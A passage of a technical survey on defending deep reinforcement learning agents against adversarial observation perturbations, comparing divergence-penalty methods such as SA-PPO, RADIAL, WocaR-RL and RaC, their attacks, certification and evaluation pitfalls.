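| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 | 234 / 98 |

The strongest attack cut the undefended agents' return by 77 to 83 per cent. Training with the penalty and Langevin search reduced the drop to 60 per cent on Hopper, 50 per cent on Walker2d and 8 per cent on Humanoid.

The defended Humanoid agent also earned a higher return than the undefended one when neither was attacked. Published settings gave the undefended agent a return of only about 2,000, so for a fairer comparison Zhang and colleagues searched for better settings and reached about 5,000. They suggest that the penalty can help in tasks with many state variables even without an attack. With SA-DDPG, the return without an attack also rose, from 1,487 to 2,186 in Ant and from 1,870 to 3,318 in Walker2d.

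Adversarial training produced Hopper agents that performed poorly even when they were not attacked in testing. One reached a return of only 174, and another, which had been attacked at every training step, reached 6. The training used the older attack through V(s), which is weak against PPO agents, so the result is evidence against this particular method but little evidence about training against a better attacker.

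In one of the four reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper by Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer objected that the paper gave no spread across training runs. This is a serious objection in reinforcement learning because two runs with the same settings can produce very different agents, and a standard deviation over 50 episodes describes only one of them. In the final paper, Zhang and colleagues responded by reporting at least 15 training runs per task for PPO and SA-PPO. The median and both quartiles of the worst return were higher with the penalty. For DDPG, they trained eleven agents per setting and reported the one with the median result under attack.

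The same reviewer complained that the paper didn't vary the attacker's limits. The final version includes curves for several values of ε, and at each value the SA-PPO agents' lowest return is higher than the undefended agents'.

SA-DDPG raised the worst return in all five of its tasks.

| Task | ε | Undefended DDPG | SA-DDPG, Langevin search | SA-DDPG, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
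| Hopper | 0.075 | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |

Neither way of solving the inner maximisation is always better. Relaxation kept the inverted pendulum at its full return of 1,000 under every attack, while Langevin search gave the better result in Ant and Hopper. Adversarial training did less damage to DDPG than to PPO but hardly protected it. With half the steps attacked, the worst return was 31 in Ant and 41 in Hopper. The clean returns of these adversarially trained DDPG agents are in the paper's full table of attacks. The summary table repeats the undefended agents' figures in their place, for example 3,302 instead of 2,694 for Hopper.

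### Why Robust Sarsa still hurts

Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked why the defended agents did worse under Robust Sarsa than under MAD, although MAD maximises the same divergence that the penalty minimises. For the Hopper agent trained by relaxation, MAD lowered the return from 3,704 to 3,443, or by 7 per cent, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,236.

Training against the largest divergence prepares an agent for attacks that seek the largest divergence, as MAD does. The penalty reduces the agent's sensitivity without removing it, and Robust Sarsa uses the remaining sensitivity to cause harm. For example, a small push at the wrong moment can topple a robot that hops on one leg. Testing with MAD alone therefore makes a divergence penalty look better than it is.

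### Certified actions

A convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action. For a Q-network, the program computes an upper bound u(s,a) on Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) over all ŝ in B(s), for every action a other than the preferred a*. If every bound is zero or less, a* stays the best action under any allowed perturbation, and the program certifies it in that state. The attack then can't change the reward or the next state at that step either.

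In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the ten-step attack described earlier, with the same limit of 1/255 per pixel. Each pair of scores again lists the score without an attack first, then the score with one. "Certified" is the share of actions in the test episodes that passed the check.

| Game | Undefended DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | Certified | SA-DQN, relaxation | Certified |
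|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 0% | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0% | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

The two Pong agents played equally well under attack, but the program certified all the actions of the agent trained by relaxation and none of those of the agent trained by gradient search. Training by gradient search widens the margin at the false frames the search finds, but it doesn't keep the relaxation's bounds close to the true range of the values. The bounds become so loose that the check fails in every state. Training by relaxation lowers the bounds that the check uses. A certification rate of zero therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, and a stronger attack than the one tested might or might not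 succeed.

In RoadRunner, fewer than half of the agent's actions passed the check, but neither the attack nor a longer one with 50 steps reduced its reward.

A certificate for every action in an episode also certifies the score of that episode. For Pong this holds for the starting positions in the test and not for others, because nobody can list all possible starts. If n states of an episode remain uncertified and the attacker can choose among m actions in each, finding the worst score means running at least mⁿ episodes. Ten such states with three actions each already require 59,049. (The paper prints the formula as nᵐ, which would give only 1,000.)

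For continuous actions, the program can certify only an upper bound on how much the action changes. In Hopper, a DDPG agent's action is a vector of three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each motor. The average bound on the length of the change in this vector fell from 2.61 to 0.05 with the penalty. For PPO agents, the program certifies an upper bound on the divergence itself.

| Task | Undefended PPO (nats) | SA-PPO, relaxation (nats) |
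|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.123 |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.098 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.53 |

Zhang and colleagues computed the undefended agents' bounds with a tighter relaxation than the defended agents', so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the penalty's benefit. A bound of 0.123 nats is still about 600 times too high to yield a limit on lost return at a discount factor of 0.99. It allows the attacker to shift Hopper's mean action by half a standard deviation at every step, and attacks on the agent trained with the penalty showed that such shifts can reduce the return by two thirds. Humanoid had by far the highest bound of the three tasks but lost the smallest share of its return, so the certified divergence doesn't rank the tasks by the harm an attack can do.

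Adding the penalty lengthens training. Training an Atari agent on a single graphics card took about 15 hours without a defence, 40 with gradient search and 50 with relaxation. The method avoids second-order optimisation, which a reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper had thought it used and had feared would require much more computation. For the simulated robots, ten search steps per state don't make training ten times slower, because the simulation takes most of the time.

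### A penalty that is too heavy

The three-state environment that Zhang and colleagues use to compare random and deterministic policies also shows the drawback of a heavy penalty. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state, going from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, and from S₃ back to S₁. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

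The example was printed with different transition rules. There, the first action moves the agent from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ to S₂, and the second action leaves it in S₂. All three entries contradict the printed rewards and the computed values, which are correct only if the first action always keeps the agent where it is and the second always moves it on.

Without an attack, the best policy moves on from S₁ and then stays in S₂ forever, which gives a return of 100. If an attacker shows the agent S₂ in place of S₁, and S₁ in place of S₂ and S₃, this policy always takes the wrong action and its return is 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a return of 50 with or without the attack. Policies that choose the right action with a probability between one half and one fall between these two policies.

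| Probability of the right action | Return without attack | Return under attack | Divergence under attack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | ∞ |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 1.76 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each point of return that the agent gains under attack lowers its clean return by one point. If fewer than half of all episodes are attacked, the policy in the first row has the highest average return of the five, even though its divergence is infinite. The last reductions in divergence also lose the most clean return per nat. Going from 0.9 to 0.75 removes 1.2 nats and loses 15 points of clean return, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 removes 0.08 nats and loses 10 points.

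The coin-tossing policy isn't the only one with a divergence of zero. The penalty is also zero for an agent that always stays, which earns 100 from S₂ or S₃ and nothing from S₁, and for an agent that always moves on, which earns about 33 from any start. If κ is so large that the penalty outweighs any reward, the trained agent ignores its observation, and the reward only determines which such policy it follows.

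A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when a good policy has to change sharply between neighbouring states. The answer depends on B(s). Suppose a car must brake within 30 metres of a wall and should accelerate beyond that, and the attacker can falsify the distance by up to 5 metres. The penalty then acts on states between 25 and 35 metres, where a false reading can fall on the other side of the threshold. At 60 metres, accelerating is correct for every reading the attacker can produce, so the car can accelerate with full confidence and incur no penalty.

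Near the threshold, though, the penalty can steer the agent towards a worse policy. Against such an attacker, the agent should brake as soon as the reading drops to 35 metres, because the car then always brakes in time. This policy switches as sharply as the old one, but five metres earlier, so it incurs the same divergence around its new threshold even though an error there does no harm. A gradual change from accelerating to braking lowers the penalty but leaves some chance of accelerating at 28 metres.

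### Forerunners in classification

The penalty was used to train image classifiers before it was used in reinforcement learning. An image classifier outputs a probability distribution over labels, as a policy does over actions, and a small change to the image can shift that distribution. Miyato and colleagues proposed virtual adversarial training in 2015 to reduce overfitting. For each image, the method finds the small perturbation that most increases the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on the original and perturbed images, and adds that divergence to the loss. Computing the divergence doesn't require the correct label, so the method also works on unlabeled images.

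TRADES, a method from 2019, uses a similar penalty for robustness. Its loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for the divergence that a perturbation can cause, and a weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper called virtual adversarial training "exactly the same regularizer" and asked for both methods to be cited, which the final paper does. Zhang and colleagues replied that their contribution is the justification for the penalty. A classifier's error on one image has no effect on the next image, whereas an agent's wrong action leads it into other states, so a reason to penalise the divergence in one setting doesn't automatically apply in the other. That defence is fair, but it rests on a bound that is far too loose to predict any of the results above, so the case for the penalty is mainly experimental.

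In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) arrived at nearly the same penalty with a different aim. They argue that physical systems mostly change smoothly, so good policies for them should be smooth too, and that penalising sudden changes leaves the agent fewer bad policies to try. They average the two directions of the KL divergence, which makes no difference for their Gaussian policies. Their σ is a learned parameter, so the penalty could push it upwards. For DDPG, they penalise either the squared distance between actions or the change in the value function when the state changes slightly.

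With the penalty, Shen and colleagues' TRPO agents learned better policies from the same amount of experience, reaching a higher average return over ten training runs in each of four simulated tasks. However, the researchers had searched for the best ε and penalty weight and left the other settings at their defaults. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the return also fell more slowly as perturbations grew. The adversarial perturbations in that test maximised the same distance that the training had penalised, so the researchers didn't test their agents against an attack like Robust Sarsa.

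### RADIAL and WocaR-RL

Two later methods try to concentrate the agent's robustness where it affects the reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Loss* introduced RADIAL, which bounds the training loss instead of the divergence. Interval bounds give the lowest and highest probability each action can have over B(s). In the PPO loss, RADIAL uses an action's lowest possible probability when its advantage is positive and its highest when its advantage is negative. Training then minimises a weighted sum of this worst-case loss and the ordinary one.

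In the car example, where one false reading lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.7 and another raises it to 0.99, RADIAL uses the 0.7 and ignores the harmless increase. For Q-networks, it penalises overlap between the chosen action's range of values and the ranges of the other actions. It gives the overlap more weight when the actions' values on the true observation are far apart, so confusing two equally good actions adds almost no penalty.

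WocaR-RL, from *Efficient Adversarial Training Without Attacking* (2022), looks beyond the current step. It learns a second value function, which estimates the return if an attacker interferes at every step from then on:

Q_worst(s,a) = average of [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · smallest Q_worst(s′,a′) ].

The minimum is over the actions a′ that the agent could choose under some observation in B(s′), and a convex relaxation is used to find these actions. The agent learns to maximize a mixture of its ordinary value function and this worst-case value function. Because a recursion computes the worst case, the designer doesn't have to train an attacker or run attacked episodes.

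WocaR-RL also uses a divergence penalty, but weights each state by the gap in value between its best and worst actions. A delivery robot that can pass a pillar on either side would incur no penalty there, however much an attack changed its choice, while a car at a dangerous junction would incur a large one. The weights come from the agent's own value estimates, so if the agent has rarely tried the worst action in a state, it may underestimate the gap and leave that state poorly protected. The plain penalty avoids this risk by treating all visited states alike.

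## Setting the penalty weight and testing the trained agent

If the penalty weight κ is too small, false observations still move the agent's policy a long way, and if it is too large, the agent neglects its task. Designers usually look for a value in between with a sweep, in which they train agents with several weights, test them and keep the best. Andam and colleagues, for example, tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 for the plain penalty. Each weight stays fixed throughout training, even though the agent's sensitivity changes as it learns. A designer also can't tell from the value of κ how much return an attacker can take away.

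Their alternative is to fix the acceptable loss and let the program find the weight. The designer chooses a tolerance η, say 20 per cent, and training maximises the clean return on the condition that

clean return − return under the worst attack ≤ η · |clean return|.

A program can solve such a problem by adding the condition to the objective with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The program raises λ while the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. An ordinary penalty is the special case in which λ never changes. Andam and colleagues call their methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint", and the version that estimates the loss from the divergence alone is RaC-SA.

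### One update of RaC-SA

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's clean return is 8, so a tolerance of 20 per cent allows it to lose 1.6. As in SA-PPO, the agent first acts without an attack, and the program bounds the largest divergence in each recorded state, here by convex relaxation. If these bounds average 0.0008 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to 0.02. With a largest reward of 1, the corrected constant 2·Rmax/(1 − γ)² is 200, and the estimated loss is

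C = 200 × 0.02 = 4.

Training now has to adjust the policy's weights to raise the return and lower C. The large constant makes the gradient of C much longer than the gradient of the return. Suppose their lengths are 600 and 3. Andam and colleagues first multiply the gradient of C by β = 3/600, which makes the two equally long, and then by λ. If λ is 0.1, the scaled gradient of C is a tenth as long as the gradient of the return, whatever the size of the constant.

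After the policy's update, the program adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − 1.6)).

With a step size ν of 0.01, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.124. This step uses the unscaled C, computed from the whole batch of recorded trajectories.

Gradient balancing also limits the penalty's influence. Andam and colleagues cap λ at a value between 0.05 and 1. While λ is below 1, the penalty's scaled gradient is smaller than the reward's, so a small step raises the return even if the two gradients point in opposite directions. In principle, this prevents the penalty from making the agent ignore its observations, which a heavy fixed penalty can do. In practice, the program estimates both gradients from small batches, and noise in those estimates weakens this protection.

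C leaves out the bound's second term, twice the constant times the distance between the old policy and the new one, because keeping it could make the updates too cautious. So the true loss can exceed the tolerance by the size of that term. In the example, an update that moves the policy by a total variation distance of 0.01 adds 2 × 200 × 0.01 = 4, more than twice the tolerance. Andam and colleagues also take Rmax from the recorded rewards, so if no recorded episode contains a crash, the constant doesn't account for one.

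At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is so loose that the condition is almost impossible to meet. Even with the highest possible return, a tolerance of 20 per cent requires an average divergence of at most 0.000002 nats. As long as C stays above the tolerance, λ rises until it reaches its cap, and from then on RaC-SA is a penalty with a fixed weight and balanced gradients. Andam and colleagues plot the return during training but not λ, so it is unclear how long the weight keeps adapting.

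RaC also requires a sweep. It replaces κ with a tolerance, a step size for λ and a cap on λ. Andam and colleagues used three tolerances, four step sizes and four caps, which makes 48 possible combinations, compared with four values of κ.

### Combining the penalty with RADIAL and WocaR-RL

Earlier experiments had often found that RADIAL and WocaR-RL withstand attacks better with a divergence penalty added. Andam and colleagues explain this by deriving a bound on lost return from each method's objective. For RADIAL the bound is

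loss ≤ −1/(1 − γ) · average of A(s,a) + 2γ·Amax/(1 − γ)² · T.

The average runs over the clean agent's states and the attacked agent's actions, Amax is the largest absolute advantage, and T is the average total variation distance between the clean and attacked policies. The first term is RADIAL's objective, apart from PPO's clipping. It accounts for the attacked agent's worse actions in the clean agent's states, and the divergence term accounts for the other states those actions lead to.

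In the mountain road example from the discussion of bounds, γ is 0.5 and the attack causes a loss of 0.0792. The two terms are 0.08 and 0.16. RADIAL's term alone, 0.08, is very close to the true loss, while the sum of the two terms is about three times the true loss. The plain bound of 0.08 is tighter than the sum, so the result explains why the two terms belong together but doesn't give a better estimate.

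The bound for WocaR-RL is

loss ≤ −1/(1 − γ) · average of A_worst(s,a) + 4·Rmax/(1 − γ)² · T,

where A_worst is an action's advantage if the attack continues afterwards, and the average runs over the clean agent's states and actions. By the performance difference lemma, the first term is exactly the loss with its sign reversed. Moving it to the left and halving both sides gives the bound for the plain penalty, with no trace of WocaR-RL, so this inequality is no separate argument for the combination.

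Another theorem in the same preprint gives a better argument. It guarantees that a new policy has a higher worst-case return than the old one if the new policy's actions have a high enough A_worst and the distances from the new policy to the old policy and to its own attacked version are small. WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack, but it selects them for the true observation. An attacked agent takes those actions only if the false observation doesn't move its policy far, and the penalty ensures this. RaC-Mono, a third method from the preprint, turns the theorem into a constraint that the worst-case return must not fall from one update to the next.

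### The test of 2026

Andam and colleagues trained eight kinds of agent on three MuJoCo tasks, giving each agent 2 million steps and the same small policy network. They attacked every agent with Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, the three attacks that learn from rewards. For each kind of agent on each task, they used 2,328 attackers, covering 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Earlier work used between 30 and 216 attackers. One such sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and all 24 took over 33,000.

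Each pair below gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across the three attack families. "Penalty" means the divergence penalty with a fixed weight.

| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
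| RADIAL + penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On Walker2d, the strongest attacker cut the return of the agent with the fixed penalty by 93 per cent and that of RaC-SA by 33 per cent. RaC-SA also did better on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, it did no better under attack, and its return without an attack was more than a third lower.

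Adding the fixed penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the lowest return in all six comparisons. The largest increase, from −89 to 4,397 for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, overstates the benefit of adding the penalty, because WocaR-RL as published already includes a weighted divergence penalty. Andam and colleagues removed it to test the rest of the method alone, so their result shows only that WocaR-RL depends on its penalty.

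The benefit of an adaptive weight is less consistent. RaC-Radial beat RADIAL with a fixed penalty on Hopper and Walker2d but scored almost 900 points lower on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL with a fixed penalty kept 4,444 points, more than RaC-SA did. A designer who already has a working sweep would probably gain more by combining the penalty with a method that accounts for rewards than by making the weight adaptive.

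### Choosing the tolerance

A lower tolerance should produce a more robust agent, but the results under Robust Sarsa don't follow that pattern.

| Task | Method | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
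| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

Andam and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 20 per cent as the most consistent choice. But for the main comparison they seem to have picked the best tolerance for each task, because RaC-SA's Robust Sarsa scores there match its scores at 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, 20 per cent on Hopper and 10 per cent on Walker2d.

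The tolerance η doesn't predict the loss either. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, RaC-SA lost 33 per cent on Walker2d, and with a tolerance of 50 per cent it lost under 4 per cent on HalfCheetah. Across the two methods and three tasks, the measured loss exceeded the tolerance in five cases out of six. The two quantities aren't quite the same, since the condition applies to discounted returns and the test adds up undiscounted rewards, but η works more like another setting to tune than a guarantee.

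### How far to trust the results

All these figures come from one preprint. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, another paper by the same three researchers, gives identical numbers for the penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

The way the researchers chose their agents also favours high scores. They discarded agents with a poor clean return, tested the others against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full sweep on those that passed, and reported the agent that did best under attack. The reported score therefore describes a selected agent rather than the result of a typical training run, and methods with more settings to try have an advantage. If every setting produced equally robust agents on average, and random variation in training gave their scores a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of four agents would score about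 500 points above the average, and the best of 48 about 1,100.

Scores also varied widely between episodes. On Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, RaC-SA scored 4,858 with a standard deviation of 1,823, and RaC-Radial scored 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002. The gains of over 3,000 points on that task are probably real, but the table isn't enough to rank the leading methods.

### Other evaluations

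Tests by other groups in 2025 confirm that the penalty alone can fail badly on Walker2d. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked agents at the same ε in each task. They added the penalty to both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer steps because it reuses old experience. The second number in each pair is again the lowest return under attack.

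| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO + penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| WocaR-RL with its penalty | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC, undefended | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
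| SAC + penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |

The penalty protected PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant but left it with 281 points on Walker2d, no better than the undefended agent. With the same penalty, SAC kept 5,180 points on Walker2d. On Hopper, SAC hardly needed a defence. How well a divergence penalty works therefore depends on the algorithm that uses it.

The collapse of PPO on Walker2d also depended on which algorithm trained the attackers. The penalised agent scored 4,101 points against SA-RL attackers trained with PPO, but 293 against those trained with SAC. Andam and colleagues trained all their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with PPO. Their 2,328 attackers therefore don't include SA-RL attackers trained with SAC, which did the most damage here, and the RaC agents may be weaker than their results suggest.

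For WocaR-RL with a penalty, the two groups report similar scores on Walker2d (3,791 and 4,444 points) but very different ones on HalfCheetah (1,566 and 4,397). The choice of attackers explains only part of the HalfCheetah gap, since PPO-trained attackers alone reduced the score of Nakanishi and colleagues' agent to about 2,600. The groups also used different code and different rules for choosing which agent to report. Nakanishi and colleagues report the agent from the median training run, tested over only 20 episodes.

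*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports heavy losses. At ε = 0.05, the usual limit for Walker2d, six attacks reduced RADIAL's score from 2,531 to 426 and WocaR-RL's from 4,226 to 1,064. SA-RL was the strongest attack on RADIAL, and PA-AD was the strongest on WocaR-RL. Under MAD, which maximises the divergence, WocaR-RL scored 4,373, slightly more than with no attack. None of these evaluations covers the RaC methods, which are newer.

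### Choosing the attackers

The settings that make an attacker strong against one agent often make it weak against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and found little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent for one defence and the strongest 5 per cent for another. Reusing settings tuned on one agent would therefore make the others look more robust than they are.

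Random search over the settings can save computation. Robust Sarsa attackers found by trying 7 to 56 random combinations never beat the best attacker from the full grid of 144, but they came closer as the number of combinations grew. Random search is therefore suitable for discarding weak agents early, but less suitable for supporting a final claim about robustness.

An agent's average return over all attackers can hide severe failures. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the highest mean and median return scored almost zero against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never failed badly. The minimum return reveals such failures but depends on a single attacker. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages the returns under the worst attackers, such as the worst 1 or 5 per cent.

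CVaR also implies that the fixed penalty's collapse on Walker2d comes from a small minority of attackers. The penalty's lowest return there was 401, compared with 2,155 for Advis, a method the preprint introduces that estimates the return under attack by reweighting recorded trajectories. But the penalty has the higher CVaR once the average includes more than the worst 2 per cent of attackers. The collapse therefore matters a great deal if the adversary can try thousands of attackers on a copy of the agent, and less if the adversary has only a few attempts.

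### A checklist for claims of robustness

- The size and units of ε. The software library that accompanies the Advis preprint rescales each sensor reading by its running mean and variance. If ε counts in such units, 0.05 means a twentieth of a standard deviation, or half a metre for a distance sensor whose readings vary by ten. An agent that moves about more has more variable readings, so the same ε can allow a larger physical error. Results at several values of ε are better than one: under Robust Sarsa, the agent with the fixed penalty on Walker2d fell from 803 points at ε = 0.05 to 107 at 0.1.

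- Whether a search or a relaxation produced the divergence. A search gives a lower bound and a relaxation an upper one, and the same researchers found a huge gap between them during training. They also found an error in the original code for Langevin search, which later projects copied. It multiplies the noise by the step size once too often. At ε = 0.05 with ten steps, that makes the noise 200 times too small, and since the search relies on noise to leave its starting point, it can report almost no divergence for a sensitive agent.

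- The number and kind of attackers. If one attacker in a hundred is devastating, a test with 30 random attackers misses it 74 per cent of the time, and a test with 216 misses it 11 per cent of the time. Random noise and MAD aren't enough. The test should include attackers that learn from rewards, tuned separately against each agent and trained with more than one algorithm.

- The number of training runs, and which one the authors report. For *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), the researchers trained 17 PPO agents per method and reported the middle result, which is a fairer picture of a method than the best of a sweep.

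- The clean return. RADIAL lost less than 1 per cent under attack on HalfCheetah, but RaC-SA scored more under attack (4,802) than RADIAL did without one (4,054).

- The spread, and whether it is between episodes or between training runs. Andam and colleagues average only the middle half of each attacker's episodes, so an agent that crashes in a fifth of them could still show no loss.

- The code behind a method's name. RADIAL's original code minimises a different loss from the one in its paper, and WocaR-RL's code omits the weights that should concentrate its penalty on critical states. Two tests of "WocaR-RL" may therefore concern different algorithms.

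## Limiting the attacker by a divergence budget

Every attacker in these tests works under a limit ε on the false observation. This limit suits a sensor with a known margin of error, but not an attacker who edits the network's weights and shows no false observation. The same ε can also barely change one agent's policy but greatly change another's. A divergence budget B instead limits the attack's effect. The attacker may produce any policy π̂ with KL(π̂‖π) ≤ B, by whatever means, and the designer works out the most harm such a policy can do. An attacker may also keep to such a budget to avoid being noticed.

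### The most harmful policy within a budget

Take a single state s, where the attacker wants the lowest possible average Q. The solution multiplies the clean probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially as the action's Q falls:

π\*(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(−Q(s,a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π(a|s) · exp(−Q(s,a)/τ).

Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. At a high temperature τ it is close to the clean policy, and at a low temperature it puts nearly all its probability on the worst action. The attacker lowers τ until the divergence reaches B.

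No other policy within the budget does more harm. Inserting the definition of π\* into KL(π̂‖π\*) and rearranging gives, for every policy π̂,

average Q under π̂ + τ · KL(π̂‖π) = −τ · ln Z + τ · KL(π̂‖π\*).

Only the last term on the right depends on π̂, and it is zero at π̂ = π\* and positive everywhere else. The left side is therefore at least −τ · ln Z, so any policy within the budget has an average Q of at least −τ · ln Z − τB. The tilted policy reaches this lower bound when its divergence is exactly B.

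Here −τ · ln Z equals −τ · ln E[exp(−Q/τ)], with the average taken over the clean policy. It is the worst-case value when the attacker faces a penalty of τ per nat of divergence instead of a fixed budget. For a fixed budget B, the worst-case value is the maximum of −τ · ln Z − τB over τ.

The car that brakes with probability 0.9 has a Q of 5 for braking and −20 for accelerating. With a budget of 0.154 nats, the right temperature is 18.5. The tilt then gives braking a probability of 0.7 and accelerating 0.3, the same attacked policy as in the running example. The penalised value −τ · ln Z is 0.35, and subtracting τB = 2.85 leaves the expected return, 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. The temperature is also the rate at which the expected return falls as the budget grows, so another hundredth of a nat would lower it by about 0.18. With a budget of at least ln 10 = 2.3 nats, the attacker can make the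 car accelerate every time.

If the policy is Gaussian and Q is linear in the action, the tilt shifts the mean by σ√(2B) and leaves σ unchanged. With σ = 0.2 and B = 0.154, the mean steering command shifts by 0.11.

This calculation is sharper than Pinsker's inequality, which would limit the car's loss to 6.9 where the true maximum is 5. It also takes account of which actions matter. At the pillar that a delivery robot can pass on either side, both actions have the same Q, so the tilt changes nothing. A false observation may not be able to produce the tilted policy, in which case the real attack does less harm than the calculation allows. If the attack continues at later steps, Q has to be the value under attack. With a price τ per nat, a recursion provides it:

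V̂(s) = −τ · ln Σₐ π(a|s) · exp(−Q̂(s,a)/τ), where Q̂(s,a) is the average of R(s,a,s′) + γV̂(s′).

### Common errors and rare disasters

Suppose the clean policy takes a harmful action with probability q. The table shows how far an attacker can raise that probability with the same 0.154 nats.

| Clean probability | Highest attacked probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.104 | 10 |
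| 0.001 | 0.051 | 51 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0175 | 17,500 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.0071 | 7 billion |

An approximation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the pattern. Raising the probability of a very unlikely event from q to a small value p requires a divergence of about p · ln(p/q) nats. Because q appears only inside the logarithm, making a disaster a million times less likely under the original policy cuts its probability under attack by little more than half.

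If a common action and a rare one are equally harmful, the attacker still gains more from the common one. With a gap of 25 in Q, the budget permits a loss of 5 in the first row and 0.44 in the fourth. But rare actions can be far worse than common ones, and a KL budget limits the harm from rare disasters much less effectively than the harm from common errors. An action that lowers the return by 10,000 and has a probability of one in a million reduces the clean agent's expected return by 0.01, which no test would detect. Under attack, it can reduce the expected return by 175.

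The attacker's influence also depends on whether the budget covers one decision or a whole episode. With a limit of 0.154 nats per decision, the attacker can make an action with a clean probability of one in a million happen at least once in 40 decisions with a probability of 51 per cent. If the limit of 0.154 nats applies to all 40 decisions together, the highest possible probability is about 2.8 per cent.

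### Heavy tails

The budget places no limit on the expected loss when the possible losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Then E[exp(−Q/τ)] is infinite at every temperature τ, so the worst-case value is minus infinity for any budget above zero.

Suppose the probability of a loss above t is 1/t², and the attacker wants to add 20 to the expected loss. Raising the probability of losses above 1,000 from one in a million to 1 per cent achieves this with a divergence of 0.082 nats. If the attacker uses losses above a million instead, their probability only has to rise to 0.00001, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. By using still larger losses, the attacker can add the same 20 with as small a divergence as desired. If the tail is light, with the probability of a loss above t equal to e⁻ᵗ, raising the same losses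 to the same probabilities requires divergences of 9.9 and 10 nats and adds only about 10 to the expected loss in each case.

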